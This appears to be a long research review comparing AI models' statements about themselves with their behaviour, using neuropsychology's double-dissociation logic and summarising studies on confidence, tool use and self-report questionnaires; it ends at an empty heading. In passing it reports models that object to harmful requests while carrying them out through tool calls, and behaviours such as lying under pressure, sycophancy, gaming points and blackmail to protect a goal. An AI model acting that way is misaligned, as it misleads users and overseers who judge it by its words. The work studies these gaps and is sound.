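A researcher can damage copies of the same artificial network as often as needed, whereas brain injuries happen once and in uncontrolled ways. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used repeated damage to a network to simulate two opposite reading disorders. One patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

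Plaut's network learned to convert the letters of 40 words into patterns of meaning features in two steps. Forward connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and then a loop of "clean-up" connections moved it towards the exact meaning. Every word used both sets of connections. Concrete words had more meaning features than abstract ones, so the loop could do more to correct their rough versions.

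Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. No part of the network dealt only with abstract words or only with concrete ones, so a researcher who inferred two such parts from the double dissociation would have been wrong. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, so each could be called a module. In that case, the researcher would be right that the network has two parts but wrong about what they do.

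Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, went further by using a network with only one pathway. It had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units, and it learned to produce the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of English verbs from their sounds. Juola and Plunkett made 1,065 damaged versions of one trained network, each missing a random 3% of its connections, so the damage varied only in location.

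Most of the damaged networks were moderately impaired. At the extremes, some did well on regular verbs and badly on irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. This is consistent with the proof that a crossover rules out a single quantity, because each random lesion removes a different set of connections. Thousands of numbers therefore vary between the networks, even though there is only one mechanism.

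Two features of the design made extreme results more likely. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so each one made up 5% of its normal score on irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which they expected damage to have the most visible effects.

A larger follow-up by Plunkett and a colleague, which Davies describes, shows how rare the pattern can be. They made 13,720 damaged networks and counted a score as spared if it was at least 95% of normal and impaired if it was at most 50%. Regular verbs were spared and irregular verbs impaired in 126 networks, and only one network showed the reverse. Two networks drawn at random would have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming such an opposite pair.

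The size of the network also matters. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an output that removing it is like removing a module. Bullinaria found that avoiding such accidents can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. He could still produce a crossover in larger networks, but only with careful balancing. Irregular items had to appear in training about 30 times as often as regular ones, and he had to compare two kinds of damage at particular levels. If this carries over to language models, removing a few connections at random should seldom produce a crossover, because these models are very large. Removing a chosen part could still produce one, as it did in Plaut's network.

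### Chater's scepticism and Davies's reply

The objection can also be made without artificial networks. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* describes one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods with nearly all the same machinery, not with separate digestive systems, and a double dissociation can come from a tiny part that isn't shared.

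Another of his examples involves no specialised part. People normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the same hand and legs, and they differ only in which injury a person can work around.

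Language models have workarounds too. If damage cuts off a model's information about its own uncertainty, the model can still base its reports on what people have written about chatbots, and its decisions to delegate on surface features of the question. Two kinds of damage could therefore produce opposite patterns of impairment just because they leave different workarounds intact.

Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering how the mind is organised, but he does not reject the evidence from patients. He says even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. Each case has to be judged on its own merits, alongside other evidence.

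Davies agrees that a double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate systems, but thinks that critics are attacking a claim that researchers in the field never relied on. No data in any science entail the theory that explains them. Researchers infer separate systems because that is the best explanation available, and a better one may turn up. He notes that reaction times don't prove theories either, yet nobody publishes papers arguing that they don't mean much.

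Davies's reply doesn't fully describe how researchers have reasoned. Teuber wrote that double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat such explanations almost as logical inferences. But the reply is a sound account of how researchers should reason, because it lets them use the networks as rival explanations instead of treating them as refutations.

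The comparison can be put in numbers. Let DD be the double dissociation, T₁ a theory with one route and T₂ a theory with two:

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The damaged networks give an estimate of 1.3 in a million for Pr(DD | T₁). To estimate Pr(DD | T₂), Davies suggests damaging a two-route network at random in the same way. Suppose opposite pairs were 100 times as common in that network, and other evidence had already made the one-route theory 1,000 times as probable as the two-route theory. The double dissociation would then be strong evidence for two routes, but the one-route theory would still be ten times as probable.

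### Picking the oddest pair

The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two networks drawn at random. A researcher who searched all 13,720 would find 126 opposite pairs, because the one unusual network forms such a pair with each of 126 others. Neuropsychologists are more like that researcher. As Juola and Plunkett point out, most people who arrive at a hospital with a head injury don't have a very interesting combination of symptoms, and it is the rare patients with one who get written up in journals.

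The same thing can happen with language models, even without any damage. Suppose 25 models would each average 70% on both a report task and a use task in the long run. A researcher tests them with 50 questions per task. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The gap between a model's two scores then has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. Among 25 models, the largest gap in each direction will average about 18 points. The researcher will typically find one model with about 79% on report and 61% on use, and another with about 61% on report and 79% on use.

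These two models differ by 18 points on each task, which is at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For a pair chosen in advance, the probability of a significant crossover by chance is about 1 in 800. But 25 models form 300 pairs, so studies that check every pair would find, on average, about three false crossovers per eight studies. Longer tests would make the false gaps smaller but not rarer, because the significance threshold would also shrink.

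In 2003, the neuropsychologist John Crawford and colleagues proposed that a patient should count as showing a dissociation only if the difference between their scores on two tasks is statistically significant. It isn't enough for the scores to fall just on either side of the lower limit of the normal range. Their Revised Standardized Difference Test, from 2005, compares the gap between a patient's two scores with the gaps in a group of healthy people.

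Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) explain in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that a gap between two task scores is more unusual when the scores are more strongly correlated. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). A gap of 1 is therefore only 0.8 standard deviations when r is 0.2, which is common, but 2.2 standard deviations when r is 0.9, which is rare. Unreliable tests lower the correlation, which Bates and colleagues warn makes false dissociations more likely.

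For language models, the other 24 models could serve as the comparison group, though models from one developer may be so alike that they count as fewer than 24 independent cases. None of these criteria corrects for searching through 300 pairs. The simplest remedy is to retest the chosen pair on new questions. If the crossover was noise, both models should return to about 70% on both tasks.

This objection is weaker for the classic patients. K.F. did badly with letters and words as well as digits, and chance does not explain a deficit that large and consistent.

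### What can stand in for a lesion

Davies sets out two more assumptions needed to infer the structure of a healthy mind from patients. The first, subtractivity, is that damage can remove or impair parts of the system but can't add new ones. The second, universality, is that all healthy people have the same basic arrangement of parts, so two patients provide evidence about one system. Whether these assumptions hold for language models depends on what is used in place of a lesion.

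| What differs between the two conditions | What a crossover supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The models differ in more than one helpful quantity, so a good report score doesn't guarantee good use | How either model works inside |
| The self-fact, within one model | Report and use don't both depend on how strongly the model encodes a fact | Whether one fact is just easier to state and the other easier to act on |
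| The fine-tuning of one original model | Training can improve report while worsening use, and the reverse | Whether report and use were separate before the training |
| The steering vector | Report and use respond differently to changes in the activations | Whether a vector changed the self-knowledge or acted directly on the output |
| The component that researchers remove | Each component matters more for one task than for the other | Whether both tasks use both components |

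Comparing different models is the easiest option, but it gives the weakest evidence about structure because the models may not share the same structure. Two models can differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning, so one could be better at reporting self-knowledge and the other at using it even if each had only a single read-out for both.

Comparing two facts within one model avoids this problem, since the weights are the same. But comparable facts are hard to find. Thousands of web pages may describe one of a model's weaknesses, while none mentions a habit it acquired in last week's fine-tuning. Researchers would need several facts of each kind, matched for how often people write about them and how hard they are to act on.

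Fine-tuned variants start from the same weights, so universality holds at the outset, but subtractivity does not, because fine-tuning can build new connections. If one variant learns to report a fact and another learns to use it, the experiment shows that the two abilities can develop separately, but not that they were separate before fine-tuning.

Steering resembles a temporary lesion because it leaves the weights unchanged and researchers can switch it off. Unlike a lesion, it also adds something to the activations, which may push them into a state that the model never reaches by itself.

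Removing a component comes closest to a brain lesion. No replacement develops unless researchers retrain the model, though other components may still compensate. Removal also restores Teuber's original requirement that the two lesions be in different places, which Davies argues can strengthen the case for separate systems. Unlike neurologists, researchers can remove 1,000 random sets of components, each the same size as the chosen set, and count how often a crossover appears. If the chosen components produce a much larger crossover than the random sets do, the chance location of the damage is no longer a good explanation. Plaut's explanation, in which both tasks use both parts to different degrees, would remain possible.

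### A single cause that looks like two systems

Suppose a developer trains a model to be a helpful assistant. The training rewards the model for asking for help when it needs it, so it gets better at deciding whether to delegate. The training also rewards modest answers to questions about itself, so the model increasingly replies that, as an AI, it can't really assess its own abilities. Before training, for 70% of questions the model correctly predicts whether it will succeed, and for 50% it chooses well whether to delegate. After training, the figures are 45% and 75%, counting each refusal to predict as an incorrect prediction.

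This crossover could be large, repeatable and free of any selection, but the model's information about itself may not have changed, and report and use may still draw on the same read-out. A single cause, the amount of assistant training, has made the model less willing to describe itself and better at acting.

Testing versions of the model saved during training would help only a little. If only the amount of training varies, and more training steadily lowers one score and raises the other, the points will lie on one falling curve, for example from (0.70, 0.50) through (0.60, 0.60) to (0.45, 0.75). Two separate systems that both change steadily with training would produce the same curve.

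A more informative test would change only the model's willingness to answer. Researchers could tell the trained model that a guess about itself is welcome, or require it to choose between "I will get this right" and "I will get this wrong". If its report score returned to about 70% while its delegation stayed the same, the training had suppressed the answers but left the underlying information intact. If the score stayed low even when the model answered every question, unwillingness could not explain the loss, and a separate problem with the read-out for report would become a more plausible explanation.

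## Correct self-statements that fail to guide action

A self-statement fails to guide action only if it is true of the case at hand, the right action depends on the fact it states, and the model still takes the wrong action. A model that says "I may be wrong about this" and then answers anyway has not necessarily ignored what it said, because answering is sensible if a wrong answer has no bad consequences.

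To be evidence of self-knowledge, the statements also have to vary with the fact they describe. Suppose a model gets 50 questions it can answer correctly and 50 it can't, and it says "I'm not sure" but gives an answer every time. On the 50 it can't answer correctly, its statement is true and it acts against it. But it says the same thing about the other 50, so the statement isn't evidence that the model had self-knowledge it failed to use.

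Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, an early attempt to test whether models can both state and act on facts about themselves. Some of its questions ask a model for such facts, while other items give instructions that the model can follow only by using them. A model could score higher on the questions simply because the instructions are harder. A stricter test has the model state a fact and act on that same fact in the same situation.

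### The room game

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) presents such a test as a text game. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. Players in the room see everything that goes into or out of three containers. Players outside learn only who enters and leaves. At the end of each story, the model is told which player will have to say what a certain container holds. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model makes one move. It can ask a player what a container holds, tell a player, or pass. Asking or telling reduces the score by half a point, and passing leaves it unchanged.

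In one scenario, all four players start in a room with three empty containers: a bag, a box and a basket. C puts an apple in the box. The model then leaves the room, some time passes, and the model learns that it will have to say what is in the box. It saw the apple go in, but the other three players are still in the room, and under the rules it would not hear about anything they moved. Ackerman counts only asking B as correct, since B can see the box and has no reason to lie. GPT-5, answering without reasoning first, chose to pass instead of asking.

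In the matching scenarios, the model stays in the room until the end, so it knows what the container holds and should pass. The two kinds of scenario count equally, so a model that always passes scores 50%, as does one that always asks its teammate. Telling is never correct in these scenarios, so a model that tells can score below 50%.

Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. When the models had to give their move without writing out any reasoning, none scored notably above 50% on self-knowledge. Newer models were no better at this than older ones, although they were much better at judging what their teammate knew. The people did well on both.

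### Two controls that locate the fault

To choose the right move, a model has to work out from the story whether it still knows what is in the container, and then pick the move that fits. Ackerman tested these steps separately. To test the first, he kept the stories but asked the model whether it knew for certain what the container held, instead of asking for a move. To test the second, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and left the rules and costs unchanged. If the model had left the room, the list included what the container had held at that point and a note that things can happen while the model is away.

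He ran both controls on a group of more capable models and on the seven weakest models still available:

| | More capable models | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move after the story | 53.2% | 39.3% |
| Correct move after the list | 91.9% | 48.9% |
| Correct answer on whether the model itself knows | 61.5% | 73.8% |
| Correct answer on whether its teammate knows | 95.0% | 86.4% |

The more capable models mostly fail at the first step. With the list, six of the seven chose the right move every time, so they understood the rules and the costs. The exception, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. But the models often failed to work out from the story that they might be ignorant, even when asked directly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered that question correctly 52.5% of the time. They had no such trouble working out what their teammate knew, so the stories weren't too confusing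 to follow. This is not a dissociation, because report and use fail together. Most likely, these models never compute whether they might be ignorant, which both the answer and the move depend on.

The weakest models, by contrast, often said correctly whether they knew, but their moves were poor and the list barely helped. Among them, only Kimi K2 improved clearly across the tasks, reaching 80.8% on self-knowledge. These models make correct self-statements that fail to guide their actions. However, their moves were just as poor when they depended on the teammate's knowledge (44.0% after the story and 51.7% after the list), so the problem wasn't limited to using self-knowledge. As with goal neglect in patients, acting may simply have been harder than reporting.

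Improving from 39.3% to 53.2% when choosing moves takes almost no self-knowledge, because a model that always passes scores 50%. Five of the seven more capable models scored exactly 50.0%, so that group may just have stopped making moves that never help. This could explain why the two groups seem to form a crossover, with the weakest models doing better when they answer in words and the more capable ones when they choose moves.

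Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to meeting the strict definition because it could perform both steps but did not combine them. It answered the question about its own knowledge correctly 77.5% of the time and always chose correctly from the list, yet only 50.0% of its moves after the story were correct. One possible reason is that the question mentions certainty and the request for a move doesn't. The model may work out whether it knows only when asked, so that information isn't available when it moves. Gemini 3 Flash was picked out of six models after the results were in, so the gap needs to be replicated on new scenarios.

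### Was passing a mistake?

The definition also requires that the right action depend on the fact, and the game's scoring leaves some doubt about that. Let p be the probability that the box still holds the apple. If B answers truthfully, the expected scores are:

passing: p

asking B: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Asking is better only if p is below 0.5, so a model that expects the others to have left the apple alone should pass, even though it doesn't know for certain what is in the box. Passing would then be consistent with saying "No, I don't know for certain."

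Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily, but they have some support. The human players generally asked when he expected them to, and so did six of the models when they had the list, with the same deduction for asking. However, the reminder that things can happen may have led those models to expect a change. A question that matched the decision would be "Is the box more likely than not to hold something else by now?" Alternatively, deducting only 0.1 points for asking would make asking the better move unless the model was more than 90% sure that the box still held the apple.

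### What a reasoning trace changes

When models could write out their reasoning before moving, the best were nearly perfect on every task, and several recent ones matched the human players on self-knowledge. In the apple scenario, GPT-5 now noted that B, C and D had stayed in the room and could have moved things, and asked B. These reasoning traces often go through what each player knows, so the model in effect writes Ackerman's list for itself. It no longer has to work out what it doesn't know and choose a move in a single forward pass.

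Reasoning doesn't always help, and some traces contain a correct self-statement followed by a move inconsistent with it. In one, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the rule that a player outside the room hears nothing about objects moved there, and added that it would therefore not know about a change. It then concluded that nothing had changed because the story mentioned no change, and it passed.

In another trace, the same model wrote that it could not be certain about a brick in a bag without information from someone in the room. It passed anyway, reasoning that asking would waste half a point if the brick was still there. Passing was defensible if a change was unlikely, so the trace does not clearly show a failure to act on a true statement.

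Ackerman also found that models did better when their traces referred to the player as "I" than as "you", up to a point. Traces that used "I" very heavily tended to contain repeated claims that the model knew the answer. These are correlations, and he did not test whether changing the pronoun changes the move.

### Is the gap special to self-knowledge?

Researchers call the general problem the knowing-doing gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of it that doesn't require self-knowledge, in which models write a correct program for solving a problem but fail to follow its steps when asked to solve the problem themselves.

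In the room game, the more capable models show a similar gap between what they know about other players and how they act. They correctly named the object that a mistaken teammate believed was in the container on 99.7% of trials. But when they had to tell a mistaken teammate the truth and leave a correctly informed one alone, only 64.3% of their moves were right, rising to 97.4% with the list. Without a reasoning trace, models tended to tell the teammate whether or not the teammate was mistaken. The 99.7% and 64.3% scores are not strictly comparable, because the question about beliefs covered only mistaken teammates. On self-knowledge, most of these models fail to get the knowledge itself right.

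Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a game called a multi-armed bandit. The player presses coloured buttons, each of which pays random amounts around its own unknown average, and tries to collect as much as possible. A standard strategy gives each button a value:

value = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed and infinite for buttons the player has never tried. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write down this strategy, compute the values and act on them.

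In 87% of cases, the model correctly calculated that the right button had the highest value, but after those calculations it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one response, it wrote that the untried buttons had infinite value, said it would explore them later, and pressed green. While some buttons are untried, a calculation can count as correct if the model merely wrote the infinity sign next to them, so 87% may overstate its understanding. Still, it had written down the information it needed. When the researchers made it try every button first, it performed almost as well as the standard strategy.

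Models sometimes fail to act on a correct probability because they don't do the arithmetic needed to choose. In a numerical task, You and colleagues gave seven models their probability of answering correctly, an expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting the expert. The models chose the option with the higher expected score on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, this rose to 83.4% to 99.7%. Neither version required the models to examine themselves, because the prompt contained the probability. Like Ackerman's list, the expected scores improved the choices by completing an intermediate step. They were less helpful in real question answering, where adding a table of scores made the three models tested 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points less accurate when they answered by themselves.

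The most direct evidence on self-knowledge comes from stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. Yet the models tested almost never abstained at penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. For example, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 or more. Only 25.6% of its decisions were the ones its stated confidence called for. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

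GPT-5-mini's confidence was also badly inflated. It differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 58 percentage points on average, so "I am 67% sure" was false. But even 67% was below the 91% needed to justify answering, and the model's real chance of being right was lower still. For most questions, its statements therefore correctly implied that it was less than 91% likely to be right, but it answered anyway. This meets the strict definition better than anything in the room game.

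The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have consulted their confidence but failed to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold in the prompt and told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below it. The models' decisions followed the threshold as the researchers varied it. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment with the threshold written into the prompt would test this explanation.

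*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar gap in decisions about when to call a tool. It defines the need for a tool by what each model can do without one, so that need is a fact about the model itself. However, it measures "knowing" by probing the model's internal states, so it compares the model's tool use with what the model encodes rather than with what it reports.

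### Hazards that a probe detects and the model misses

Probe results can suggest that a model knows much more than it acts on. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 400 short patient cases and asked it to flag any that needed action. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. The model flagged 65 of these (45.1%), while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

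AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The 45.1% figure is the share of hazards caught. Basu and colleagues subtract it from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but this difference has no clear meaning because the two figures measure different things.

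A fairer comparison uses the probe's yes-or-no decisions. At its best layer, it classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught at least 129 of the 144, or 90%. The gap is therefore real on these cases, though other features of the study make it look larger than it is:

- The program that scored the replies searched for set phrases. It counted "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised the model's score from 45.1% to 72.9%.
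- A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases specially for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Simply calling every specially written case hazardous would give an AUROC of about 83%.
- The probe already reached 96% at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing. Much of what it detected may have been wording.

The study also does not show a correct self-statement that failed to guide action. A hazard in a patient's message is a fact about the world, and the researchers did not ask for a report separate from the model's advice. They compared information encoded in the model with its output. Their attempts to steer the model suggest that this information and the output are only loosely connected. The most successful steering vector corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught.

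Basu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model "knows that it knows", because a direction in its activations partly separated the hazards it caught from those it missed. But that direction could instead reflect how obvious each hazard was, which the model could represent without knowing anything about its own knowledge.

### Refusing in words and complying in tool calls

Models that can use tools sometimes object to a request and carry it out in the same session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, in five languages. Of the 16,822 cases in which models made tool calls with substantial content, 8.57% combined a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection. For example, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

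The rate was 50.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.0% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantial calls. The overall figure is uncertain because another language model assigned the labels. One researcher checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with 14 of the 21 that the model had labelled as a refusal with a harmful call. Adjusting for such errors gives an overall estimate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of the harmful calls that accompanied a refusal still changed the company's records or settings.

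This say-do gap matters for anyone who checks a model's safety by reading its replies, but it mostly falls outside the strict definition, which requires a correct statement about the model itself. "I can't help with that" is about the model's own conduct, but it is false if the model also makes the harmful tool call. "This is illegal" may be true, but it is about the request.

Each session allowed up to five steps, and the labels depended on the final text and all the calls before it. A model could therefore have made the harmful call first and objected afterwards, too late for the objection to affect that call. Separating the sessions in which the objection came first would show how often a model acted against what it had already said.

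## Self-descriptions that do not match behaviour because they are wrong or generic

A model can fail to use self-knowledge only if it has that knowledge. If it claims that it never gives in to pressure and then gives in, the claim was false. Many reported gaps between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour come from false claims like this one.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that four models all claimed to always refuse requests for advice on poisoning animals. When tested on differently worded harmful requests, they scored between 0.21 and 0.72 for consistency with this rule. Two of them, DeepSeek and Llama, also claimed that they would never help promote a religion, yet complied with nearly every such request, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Since the four models gave the same description of themselves but behaved differently, the description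 probably reflects how an AI assistant is supposed to behave rather than how any of them does.

A generic self-description can happen to be true, but its accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could give the same description without knowing anything about its own behaviour.

### Personality questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models two psychological questionnaires used with people, one on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a test of risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards earned points and others lost them. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could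 change their answer. Other tasks measured implicit bias and honesty about confidence.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to play an agreeable character greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

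These results don't establish that the models described themselves wrongly. Even in people, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. The models were also judged against the human pattern, and a model could describe both its agreeableness and its sycophancy accurately without the two being linked as they are in people.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed the first problem by writing 300 new questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation. Their answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. A panel of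 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them.

Averaged over the five traits, the models' self-reports correlated 0.09 with the human ratings, while the human and machine ratings correlated 0.51 with each other. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low figure, since a perfect self-report could still have reached between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Self-report failed most clearly on guardedness, which people rated most reliably but where the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, and the raters placed it slightly above.

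Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Models that called themselves wordy did not clearly write more words (correlation 0.12). For responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with machine ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked only the machine ratings might therefore have trusted the self-reports.

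The questionnaire format may explain some of the failure. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements. Comparing models is also a demanding test, because a model might know in which situations it tends to refuse without knowing that it refuses more than other models do.

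### A common cause, or priming within one conversation

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, then looked for conditions in which self-reports do predict behaviour. They used a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which asks about one specific action instead of general character. For example, it replaces an item about being a cautious person with one about intending to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

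They tested 11 models on four tasks, with the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. This comparison helps distinguish two reasons why a self-report might match behaviour. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both its answers and its actions. Alternatively, the questionnaire may prime the model, which then acts consistently with it because it is still in the prompt when the task begins. Saxena and Upadhyay's inserted sentences about confidence, which changed how often models called a tool, worked in a similar way to priming. A match caused by priming should disappear when the task starts in a new conversation, but one caused by a stable tendency should remain.

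| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The models described their sycophancy similarly in both settings (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour in one did not predict their behaviour in the other. Filling in the questionnaire had changed how they acted. Overall, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations, while Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the match with behaviour for any model. The Big Five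 questionnaire barely predicted behaviour in either setting.

The correlation on implicit bias was negative, so stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped word associations. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute both to training. A self-report can therefore correlate reliably with behaviour and still be false.

Kocielnik and colleagues' scoring makes the surviving correlations hard to interpret. Each questionnaire had two versions about opposite policies, such as avoiding bias and going with one's intuition, and the sign of the behaviour score depended on the version. A model that behaved identically after both versions would get two different scores. If it also endorsed one policy more than the other, its self-reports and scores would correlate even though its behaviour never changed. The researchers report that the result for implicit bias remained when they analysed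 the contrast between the two versions, but they could not make a clean check of this kind for honesty.

Neither priming nor a common cause requires self-knowledge. If the model is primed, its behaviour follows the text in its context. If there is a common cause, training could have taught the model to behave carefully and separately taught it to call itself careful, so the description need not draw on any information about the behaviour.

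### Is the answer about this model?

If self-descriptions are generic, a model's answers about itself should predict its behaviour no better than its answers about AI in general do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking models how often they would do something in various situations, then changing whom the question was about.

In their sycophancy test, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects. Whenever it is right, a user insists that another option is correct. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Let yᵢ be that rate in subject i, and ŷᵢ the rate the model predicts. The score is the correlation across subjects:

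r = corr(ŷ, y)

A model scores 1 if its predictions rise and fall exactly in line with its behaviour, and 0 if the two are unrelated or if it makes the same prediction for every subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted from a description of the test that it would never give in on any subject, so it scored 0 for identifying where it was weakest.

Blandfort and Pawar ran nine such tests on 12 model configurations: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the last three each tested with and without reasoning. They left out cases where a model's behaviour was too constant or too noisy to predict. The table shows the average scores when the models saw the exact test items.

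| Measured behaviour | Asked about "you" | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Abandoning correct answers when a user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 |
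| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die to protect a goal | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking about "you" worked clearly better than asking about AI in general only on the two airline tests, which had just seven situations each. Across all nine tests, asking about AI in general was at least as good. The 95% interval for the advantage of asking about "you" was −0.10 to 0.03, so any real advantage is likely to be small.

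Giving the models more information improved their predictions, but making the question about themselves did not:

| Information available | Who answered, and about whom | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
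| The model's measured rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | The other models, each about itself | 0.35 |

The last row resembles Moran and Whiting's finding that the average opinion of many models predicts a model's success better than its own opinion does. The comparison favours the other models, because averaging cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison matches a single model's answers with its own behaviour and then with each other model's behaviour. The scores were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so a model's answers about itself described other models almost as well as they described that model.

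Claude Sonnet 4's advantage in reading a record could also arise because it forecasts better than some of the models. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models read their own records and each other's. The models predicted behaviour about equally well from their own records (0.24) and from each other's (0.25).

### Was there anything individual to know?

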